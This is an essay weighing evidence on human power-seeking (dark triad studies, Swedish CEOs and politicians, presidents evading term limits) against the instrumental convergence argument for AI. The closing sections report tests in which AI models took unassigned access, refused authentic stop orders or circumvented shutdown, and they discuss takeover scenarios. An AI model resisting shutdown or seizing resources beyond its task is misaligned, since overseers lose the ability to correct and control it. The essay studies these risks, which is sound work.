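Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, pooled 143 studies, many of them of offenders. Intelligence had a correlation of 0.02 with both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −0.08 with psychopathy (34,253 people). This negative correlation came mainly from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy, while its superficial charm and manipulation were unrelated to intelligence.

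One of Michels's results is harder to interpret. Several research teams supplied original data on 966 people, who on average had high psychopathy scores and slightly low IQs. The correlation between psychopathy and IQ was mostly around −0.1 within each team's data, but −0.32 in the combined data. Michels suggests that each sample covered too narrow a range of people to show the full link. But combining samples can also create a link. If one team tested violent offenders with low IQs and another tested milder cases with higher IQs, the combined data would show a negative correlation even if there were none within either group.

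Single studies sometimes differ from the average. Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological surveys, found a correlation of −0.20 between IQ and narcissism among 701 people. Stanek and Ones found a correlation of 0.10 between Machiavellianism and one kind of reasoning, in four samples with 72,153 people. None of these results suggests that exploitative people are especially clever, so any advantage they have in gaining power probably comes from something else, such as boldness.

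There is less evidence on social dominance orientation (SDO). Dolan (2025), in *Adolescents with authoritarian leanings exhibit weaker cognitive ability and emotional intelligence*, reports on a Belgian study of 507 people aged 15 to 22. People with lower cognitive ability scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, but cognitive ability was more weakly linked to SDO. People who were worse at recognising and understanding emotions scored higher on SDO, and this skill predicted SDO better than cognitive ability did. When the researchers accounted for emotional skill, cognitive ability no longer had a significant effect on SDO.

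"Equally able" can mean several things. Anna and Ben may have the same IQ, but if Anna is much better at reading people, she will probably find it easier to influence them and may enjoy it more. The pooled studies of general ability can't rule this out.

### Gifted children in middle age

A weak link across the whole population could also hide a stronger one among very able people, who have the best chance of getting powerful jobs. The closest thing to a test is an American study that has followed mathematically gifted children since the 1970s. Its participants were 1,037 boys and 613 girls who were in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at about 13. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) describes what they said about their careers, families and priorities some four decades later.

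As a group, the participants had done far better than one would expect of people picked at random. Of them, 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, 2.4 per cent were lawyers at major firms or organisations, and 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university. The Association for Psychological Science's *Gifted Men and Women Define Success Differently, 40-Year Study Shows* quotes Lubinski as saying that they had become leaders in their professions. The small share who were top executives doesn't show how many wanted to be, since there are few such jobs.

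Their stated priorities are more informative. ETH WPF's *Life Paths of Math Fe/male Talents* reports that the men more strongly preferred high-impact careers and were willing to spend more time on them, while the women more strongly preferred advancing family and community and devoted more time to both. In WIA Report's *Study Finds That Academically Gifted Men and Women Have Differing Views* (2014), Benbow says that the two sexes valued career, community and family "somewhat differently" and were equally happy with how their lives had turned out.

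Benbow's explanation is that both sexes used their abilities to create resources, which gave them the freedom to act on their preferences. If that is right, ability removes some of the obstacles that stop people from doing what they want, without making them want the same things. Preferences should therefore matter more among gifted people than among others.

But these findings are a weak test of whether equally able people differ in how much they want power. They compare the averages for men and women, who did not have equal opportunities. Benbow told the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center that universities have since become more welcoming to women in mathematical fields, so some of the difference in priorities may reflect what seemed possible at the time. Participants also gave their priorities in middle age, and by then they may have come to value the lives they ended up with. Nor does a high-impact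 career have to involve power over anyone, as when a mathematician works 70 hours a week on a proof.

The participants also differed in ability. The top 1 per cent begins about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, and the top 1 per cent of that group begins more than 3.7 above it. The gap between those two cutoffs is as large as the gap between an average person and someone who just makes the top 8 per cent. Their verbal and social skills may have differed even more.

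### Swedish chief executives

Another approach is to look at how able people were before they gained power. Sweden has unusually good data on this because nearly all Swedish men used to take two days of military tests at about 18. They took written tests of cognitive ability, and a psychologist interviewed them about their everyday lives. Men scored higher in the interview if they seemed willing to take responsibility, independent, outgoing, persistent and emotionally stable. Being keen to serve in the army did not raise their score.

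In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked these scores to the later careers of 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company between 2004 and 2010. The table covers companies with assets above 10 billion Swedish kronor (about $1.3 billion).

| Measure at about 18 | Share of men who scored below the typical large-company chief executive |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
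| Interview | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |

The chief executives of large companies were clearly abler than average, but fewer than one in five were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability, and about one man in six scored higher than the typical one. Adams and colleagues' counts imply that there were only about 145 of these chief executives, so if cognitive ability alone decided who got the jobs, all of them would have come from roughly the top 0.01 per cent of men.

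One would expect this pattern if getting to the top depends on many things at once. A candidate may need to be able, well connected, lucky and willing to give up evenings and weekends. The most able men are rare, and most of them will lack at least one of the other advantages, so the winners will usually be good in every respect but outstanding in few. If all these influences follow bell curves, a typical chief executive at the 83rd percentile of cognitive ability suggests a correlation of only about 0.25 between cognitive ability and whatever decides who gets the job. For the three measures combined, the correlation is about 0.4.

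Much of the selection must therefore depend on things the army did not measure, possibly including the wish for power. The data can't show how important that wish is, because nobody measured these men's power motives, and luck or connections would produce the same pattern.

The interview may have measured part of the power motive. Its score was the best predictor of becoming a chief executive, with almost twice the weight of cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues call the score "noncognitive ability", but it includes willingness to take responsibility, which is close to what Suessenbach and colleagues call the leadership motive. Employers who look for "leadership ability" may therefore be partly choosing people who want to lead.

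Adams and colleagues doubt that preferences alone can explain why so many talented men don't run large companies. About 18,000 men who had scored better than the typical large-company chief executive were working in management, more than 100 for every man running a large company. They had chosen a career that could in principle lead to that job, so most presumably didn't dislike authority. Some may have held a top job before or after the seven years the study covered.

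This argument is sound in that 18,000 men can't share 145 jobs, however much they want them. But being a manager doesn't show that someone wants to run the company, and a manager might happily lead a team of six for the rest of his career. Asking these men which promotions they had sought and which they had turned down could distinguish those who tried to reach the top jobs and failed from those who never tried.

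### Swedish politicians and their brothers

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study Swedish politicians. In cognitive ability, the average mayor had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, ahead of about three in four men, and the average member of parliament 0.84 above, ahead of about four in five. Mayors had also scored 0.70 above average in the interview. Doctors, lawyers and academics scored higher than mayors on the cognitive tests, but academic economists and political scientists had some of the lowest interview scores among the elite professions.

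Family advantages explain only a small part of this. Politicians also outscored their own brothers. The gap in cognitive ability was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the general population, and the gap in interview scores was 78 per cent as large. The incomes of elected councillors' fathers were almost perfectly representative of the country, unlike those of the fathers of doctors and of large companies' chief executives.

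Ability therefore helps people gain office, but it doesn't explain why they want it. Able people can usually earn more elsewhere, and Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians had earned well before taking office. Standard economic theory predicts that such people should avoid politics. Some of them do respond to money, since top local politicians were abler where mayors were paid more. But even in local parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post, politicians were considerably cleverer than their average neighbour. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that many people have a strong intrinsic motivation to serve. Earlier interviews with Swedish politicians suggest that this motivation includes caring about policy and enjoying the company of others who do, so it is not purely a wish for power.

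Most people in Sweden could stand for local office, but few do. Candidates need to join a party and get a place on its list. The vast majority of individual campaigns cost less than $600, and the party or its donors usually cover that. Between 1982 and 2010, a little over 200,000 people stood for a municipal council or the national parliament, which is about 1.4 per cent of the roughly 14 million people aged 16 or over in Swedish registers for a similar period.

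Many of the others had no real chance of getting on a candidate list, and some were too young or had only recently arrived in the country. Most council seats also involve unpaid evening work and carry little power. Still, the figure suggests that most people don't try to gain power whenever trying takes little effort.

The experiments in which people could pay to decide a stranger's earnings are a cleaner test, because everyone received the same kind of offer and needed no special skill to accept it. Some people paid to choose and others paid to avoid choosing, which differences in opportunity or intelligence can't easily explain. The stakes were tiny, though.

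### Presidents at the end of their terms

The stakes are much higher for a president whose legal term is about to end. Presidents know how to win power, and they often control the institutions that are supposed to remove them. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced the strategies of 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms made a serious attempt to stay, and two thirds of those succeeded, according to a passage by three of the researchers in *The Atlantic*, reprinted in Democracy Chronicles' *how authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*.

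Of every 90 presidents who reached their term limit, about 30 tried to stay and 20 succeeded. The other 60 left without a serious attempt. One could take this as evidence that most people will give up great power when the law requires it, but that about a third will not.

Neither reading is reliable, because a president who leaves office may have wanted to stay. Some have no realistic way to stay because their party, the army or the voters would turn on them. The high success rate suggests that presidents tend to try when they expect to win. If so, many of the 60 may have wanted to stay just as much as the 30 who tried.

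Versteeg and colleagues found that courts were mostly ineffective at stopping presidents' attempts to evade term limits and often approved them. They suggest that broad resistance movements might work better. This fits the evidence that people in small groups band together against dominant leaders, although a president is much harder to remove than the leader of a small group.

The type of term limit may matter too. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that only makes them sit out a term, because they can hope to return. Vladimir Putin, for instance, stepped down as Russia's president in 2008, became prime minister and was president again in 2012. Their argument is based on incentives rather than a count of cases, but if they are right, some presidents who obey the limit still hope to return to office.

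Presidents who try to stay past their term limits may not enjoy power for its own sake. They have good reason to stay if they expect to go to prison after leaving office or believe a successor will undo years of their work. How presidents respond to term limits is therefore better evidence of how people act when power is within reach than of why they want it.

Presidents are also an unusual group. Most spend years competing for the job, so people with little wish for power have mostly dropped out long before. The share of presidents who try to stay in office is therefore a poor guide to what most people would do in their place. Comparing presidents with one another also understates how much the power motive matters. If nearly everyone in a group wants power strongly, differences in what they do will depend largely on opportunity, just as height does little to explain who scores most on a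 professional basketball team, although it helps a great deal in getting onto one.

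## Whether human differences count against convergent power-seeking

Several scientists and writers have argued that clever machines need not want power, because clever people often don't. This is an objection to the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that capable agents will tend to pursue certain means, such as power and resources, because they help with so many final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the thesis in the case of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012.

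Bostrom listed five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even a robot that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that many, perhaps all, of these means are kinds of power.

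The thesis worries people because an AI agent far more capable than humans might take control of things that humans need. It could do this without ill will, because control would help it reach its goal. Bostrom also holds that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals, so a highly intelligent machine could have no goal except making paperclips.

### The objection

The objection from human differences has two premises and a conclusion:

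1. Equally capable people differ greatly in how much they seek power.
2. If capable agents converged on seeking power, equally capable people would not differ so much.
3. So capable agents do not converge on seeking power.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The writers who inspired the objection put it more loosely.

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Humans have both intelligence and this drive, they argued, because they evolved as competitive primates, but AI systems did not evolve. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but have no clear dominance hierarchy. They added that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

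LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, returned to the subject in a 2023 social media post. He argued that the drive to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, because some people have it and others don't, and chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it too. He added that politicians and business leaders often employ people cleverer than themselves, most of whom have no wish to take over.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker accused AI pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He suggested that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Ceglowski described a roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met and spent his time playing *World of Warcraft* and smoking cannabis.

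In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the most powerful people are not the best at abstract reasoning, because power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get others to cooperate. He accepts that an AI system could seek power, but doubts that training a system to be good at tasks such as coding brings it much closer to having power.

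The premise that equally capable people differ is well supported. People with the same score on ability tests differ in dominance and ambition almost as much as people in general do. Some of the critics' examples are weaker. Men score higher than women on social dominance orientation, but the two groups overlap a lot, and in two samples of employees women were as keen to lead as men were. Patel suggests that extreme power may be more closely linked to height than to intelligence, but the chief executives of large Swedish companies stood out more for cognitive ability than for height.

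LeCun and Zador's remark that power-seekers are rarely the cleverest would be true even if intelligence made people much more likely to seek power. If the cleverest 1 per cent were five times as likely to seek power as everyone else, they would still make up only about 5 per cent of power-seekers.

The objection therefore depends on whether convergence would make equally capable people behave alike.

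### Three claims about power

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of the argument that AI will seek power, separates claims that discussions of convergence often conflate.

| Claim | What it means | What human differences show |
|---|---|---|
| Power is useful | Having more power would improve an agent's chances of reaching a wide range of goals | Nothing |
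| Agents pursue power | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue it | The tendency is uneven, and other considerations can outweigh it |
| Agents pursue power to a catastrophic degree | They are likely to pursue so much that success would permanently disempower humanity | Little, because hardly any human attempts this |

In defining convergence, Bostrom moves from the claim that power is useful to the claim that many agents will pursue it. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals at once, and something useful for one goal can be bad for the others.

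Ben's refusal to apply for the headship has no bearing on whether the headship would be useful. Regular exercise keeps people alive and well, which helps them with almost anything they want to do, yet many capable people never exercise.

Human differences bear on the claim that agents pursue power, but they refute only an extreme version of it, in which every capable agent grabs as much power as it can. Ben is a counterexample to that version, and so are most people. Bostrom said that many agents are *likely* to pursue the convergent means, which leaves room for exceptions and differences of degree. People vary enormously in how much money they try to earn, yet nearly everyone wants some. Similarly, most people want some control over their own lives, even if they don't want to run a department.

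Human behaviour is much more uniform when it comes to catastrophic power, since hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing. This is a better objection to the thesis than the one from human differences, because it relies on how alike people are. But almost nobody has ever had a realistic chance of ruling the world, so nobody knows how many people would turn it down.

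### The company and the cheque

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers the objection from human behaviour in a report on the risk from power-seeking AI. He accepts that people often don't seem to seek power. Few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return doesn't justify the effort, but most would walk across the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque.

According to the reply, people weigh how much they would gain, multiplied by their chance of getting it, against the downsides of trying. Suppose Anna and Ben measure everything by how many weeks of holiday they would give up to get or avoid it. They value money and influence equally and differ only in how much they dislike the work involved. The figures are invented, and those for the downsides already account for how likely they are.

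| Option | Chance | Worth if it succeeds | Chance × worth | Cost to Anna | Cost to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding a billion-dollar company | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 weeks | 0.1 | 100 | 200 |
| Applying for the headship | 1 in 2 | 60 weeks | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Crossing the street for the cheque | Almost certain | 1,000 weeks | 1,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Neither of them founds a company, and both collect the cheque. Only the headship separates them, although it would be equally useful to both. Differences in taste decide what people do when the gains and the costs are of similar size. When the gain is overwhelming and the cost is trivial, tastes hardly matter. (Some people found companies anyway, often because they enjoy the work, which turns a cost into a benefit.)

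This shows that the premise about convergence is false as it stands. Two equally capable agents can have the same instrumental reason to seek power and still behave differently because they also care about other things. Most careers offer modest power and require considerable sacrifice, so one would expect people to differ in their career choices.

The reply also makes the thesis harder to test, since anyone who turns down power might have thought the drawbacks too great. A fair test would offer people a great deal of useful power with almost no drawbacks, which researchers can't easily arrange. The experiments in which people pay for power remove everything that makes it useful, and presidents who leave on time may have had no realistic way to stay.

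It also doesn't follow that a very capable AI system would be in the position of someone crossing the street. Greater ability should improve its chance of success, and defenders of the thesis sometimes add that such a system could acquire power at little cost. Gallow replies in *Instrumental Convergence?* that a cost is something an agent doesn't want to bear. Saying that the costs would be low for a superintelligent machine therefore assumes something about what the machine wants, and the thesis was supposed to work without any such assumption.

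### Cheap power that people refuse

The cheque is an unusually easy case because it harms nobody. Thorstad's harder case is robbing a bank. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it. Some people even refuse power that is legal and almost free, like those who paid to avoid making a choice for strangers in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment.

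Carlsmith has since accepted much of this, and in a 2025 essay calls the earlier account of convergence too amorphous, because showing that an agent has *some* incentive to seek power is not enough. One also has to ask how content the agent is without power, how much it values what it would gain, how strongly it objects to the steps involved, how much it fears failure, and how likely it thinks success is.

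Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and she would have to flee abroad under a new name. Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on her preferences, but invented ones can illustrate how they combine. Suppose she rates keeping her job at 10, life on the run with the money at 40, and a failed attempt at −30. Her dislike of lying and stealing takes 15 off the value of success.

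The theft is then worth 0.5 × (40 − 15) + 0.5 × (−30), or −2.5, so she stays in her job. If the odds of success rose above about 73 per cent, the theft would be worth more than 10 and she would steal. But if her dislike of stealing were 35 instead of 15, even a theft certain to succeed would be worth only 5, so she would not steal whatever the odds.

So moral objections, unlike fear of failure, can still deter people when success is guaranteed. The counter-reply to Carlsmith's cheque is therefore good, because some capable agents turn down power that is easy to take if they object to how they would get it.

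How far this should reassure anyone about AI depends on whether AI systems have comparable scruples. Human scruples vary, and people high in psychopathy have fewer. In 2024, Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* explained why the classic argument for AI risk pays little attention to scruples. That argument is usually about a system that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. If a rule against lying blocked one route, the system could find another that involved no lying, or nothing it classed as lying. If it had only a few difficult routes, even fairly crude inhibitions might stop it.

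A commenter on that essay doubted that a takeover would be worthwhile even for an unscrupulous agent. The commenter argued that war is wasteful and risky, whereas an AI system that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy a vast number of them. If agents with different values always had good reason to seize power from one another, the commenter added, human history would contain far more attempts to do so. This is a fair point about people, who are roughly equal in strength and have laws to rely on, but it is less clear that an agent much stronger than its trading partners would still prefer trade.

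### Predicting an agent whose goals are unknown

Some philosophers have tried to use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to find out how much convergence there is. They imagine an agent with random goals that always chooses what best serves them. If most random goals favour one choice over another, instrumental convergence favours that choice.

Gallow finds much less convergence than Bostrom claimed. Random goals make an agent somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, protect its present goals, and give it more choices later. But Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, intelligence, technology or resources. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. Similarly, becoming a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow won't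 try because it would take too much time.

Gallow also warns against defining power in a way that makes the thesis trivially true. If power means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, every agent has a use for it, but the same is true of the ability to dance the Macarena without giving anything up, so nothing interesting follows about what agents will do.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and thinks it contains an important truth, but also shows that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose Anna must choose between training as a lawyer and training as a doctor. Each would give her options that the other wouldn't. If she wants to change the law, she will find legal training more empowering, but if she wants to work in refugee camps, she may prefer medical training.

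The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For example, an agent might be equally likely to favour any one of 100 possible futures. If one choice leaves 50 of them within reach and another leaves the other 50, nobody can predict which the agent will choose. But if one choice leaves 99 within reach and the other only one, there is a 99 per cent chance that the agent will want the first.

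This result further weakens the objection from human differences. A lawyer, a doctor and a department head have different kinds of power, but none of them has anywhere near 99 out of 100 futures within reach. Even on Tarsney's fairly favourable view, then, the thesis makes no firm prediction about most of the choices people face, so differences in how people make those choices can't refute it.

If this result predicts little about agents with modest opportunities, the case for expecting AI systems to seek power depends heavily on whether any of them will have a realistic chance of near-total control. Tarsney's proof also assumes an agent that weighs every option perfectly, which no human does and AI systems may not do either.

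### A reason without a drive

LeCun, Zador and Pinker mostly attack the idea that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. In his later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that reasoning and the wish to dominate rivals occur together in humans only because natural selection is competitive. This is probably right, but Bostrom agrees that intelligence doesn't bring any particular final goal. The convergence thesis is about wanting power as a means, and an agent can have a reason to seek power without liking it, as Ben would if he applied for the headship only to escape a controlling boss.

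The same thing can happen in very simple machines. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying hidden and the seekers only for finding them. The hiders learned to take control of the blocks and to lock away ramps that the seekers might have used. They had no evolutionary history of competing for mates, and they took control of these objects simply because they were useful. The experiment shows that power-seeking doesn't require a drive for power. It doesn't show that power-seeking is common, because the blocks and ramps were almost the only things that mattered in the small simulated world.

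The critics could reply that an agent without a drive for power should stop once it has enough. Some evidence from people supports this, since their desire for power falls when they gain autonomy. Bostrom answers that an agent might never be quite sure it has enough. An AI system told to make a single paperclip might take over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists.

Carlsmith points out that the takeover would have to be almost free of risk. If the system is already 99.9 per cent sure that it has made its paperclip, more power can improve its odds by at most 0.1 percentage points. By its own standards, it would be a mistake to follow any plan that had a greater than 0.1 per cent chance of getting it shut down and its paperclip destroyed. An agent with a limited goal and no love of power therefore has a reason to seek great power only when it can do so at almost no risk. An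 agent that enjoyed power, or had a goal it could never finish, would accept much greater risks.

### The few who seek power most

Even if most capable agents have little interest in power, the exceptions may matter more than the average. In a country of 10 million adults, a level of ambition found in one person in 10,000 would still be found in 1,000 people. These are also the people most likely to compete for powerful positions, and the fact that most others would be harmless in office is little reassurance if they never run.

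How much the ambitious few matter depends on whether everyone else can stop them. Small groups often resist members who try to dominate them, but large states are worse at this, which is how some presidents outstay their terms. So human differences make a population safe only if the ambitious few face enough resistance.

This problem is worse with AI systems because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, all with much the same dispositions. Each person has a different upbringing and mostly different genes, so one tyrant's neighbours are unlikely to be tyrants as well. A reader replying to Patel argued that thousands of near-identical copies could work together in ways that humans would find hard to prevent or even detect. Human leaders, by contrast, have to win the cooperation of people with goals of their own.

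Variety could still help if different companies' models had different dispositions and kept one another in check. But if a single model did much of the world's work, its character would matter far more than the average character of all models.

### One species as evidence

Humans are a single species and a small, unusual sample of the minds that could exist. They have similar brains and lifespans, and none is strong enough to ignore everyone else. If all capable humans sought power, that might be a quirk of primates, and if none did, it might only show that no human can get enough power to make trying worthwhile.

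The critics use human examples selectively. LeCun and Pinker dismiss conquerors and despots as products of a particular evolutionary history, but their own examples, the contented staff member and the woman with no wish to dominate, have the same history. If that history makes ambitious people a poor guide to AI, the same is true of unambitious people.

Other animals add a little to the evidence from humans. Dominance rankings can occur without much intelligence, as in crayfish, and intelligent animals such as female elephants can lack a clear ranking. But animals can't plan how to use power years from now, so they can't show whether an agent that plans far ahead would want it.

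Defenders of the thesis have a similar problem, because the random goals in their arguments are an equally poor guide to real AI systems. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with a comparison to car parts. Most possible arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that doesn't mean a real car probably won't start, because engineers didn't arrange its parts at random. Developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random either, so what most possible minds would do matters only to the extent that developers fail to control which kind they build.

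### Assistants that don't want to be in charge

LeCun hopes developers will build AI systems that are like a brilliant staff member who has no wish to replace the boss. Such people are common, and some are extremely able, so high ability and little ambition can go together in one person. Human differences are most useful to the debate because they refute the claim that a capable assistant must want to be in charge.

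Tests on AI models offer some support too, though they are crude. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models carried out 2,800 maintenance tasks on a simulated computer system, where they could take extra access or resources but didn't need to. After correction for false alarms, the models sought power in between 0 and 5.6 per cent of tasks. The highest figure, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came partly from the model starting work that nobody had yet assigned. The models differed far more in how they responded to an order to stop that contained the correct security code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 per cent of these orders and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent, while two other models showed no resistance. *SysAdmin* does not count refusals as power-seeking, and the models usually gave the reason that the order might be fake. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*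 (Thorstad, 2026) discusses another test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models to solve maths problems and then warned them that the next request would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to allow it, the figure fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. So models of broadly similar ability can differ greatly, as people do. Thorstad cautions that this was one task with nothing harmful at stake, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. The maintenance tests are also limited because a single AI model judged the results and each task allowed at most 25 steps, which leaves little time for extra power to be useful. Companies have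 also released stronger models since.

It is harder to say whether developers can reliably produce the assistant that LeCun describes. An employer can choose from many candidates and watch the one it hires for years. AI developers instead train a system by rewarding the behaviour they want, and the system may learn something slightly different. Thorstad describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value keys for their own sake, and where they were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. If power regularly helped an AI system do well in training, the system might come to want power in the same way, without anyone having designed it to.

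Thorstad doubts that such errors would grow into a wish to disempower humanity. Modern language models learn from text on almost every subject and understand instructions much better than the key-collecting agent did. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood what people want, but weaker evidence about how a more powerful system would act, since a person can explain why stealing is wrong and still steal.

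The staff member's good behaviour also has causes other than a lack of ambition. Colleagues would notice an attempt to take over, the law forbids some ways of doing it, and the salary makes the present arrangement worth keeping. Carlsmith observes that societies prevent crime both by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with, and he expects AI safety to need the same combination. Stalin was once a party administrator whom many colleagues underestimated, and his later conduct shows that people can defer to others only for as long as they have to.

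LeCun's assistants would therefore be safer if their developers also limited what the assistants could do. Many useful tasks are too short for seeking power to help. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code has no time to acquire more computers and benefit from them. But companies also want systems that can run a business or manage a pension for years, and an assistant with such a long-term goal would have the time to gain power and a use for it.
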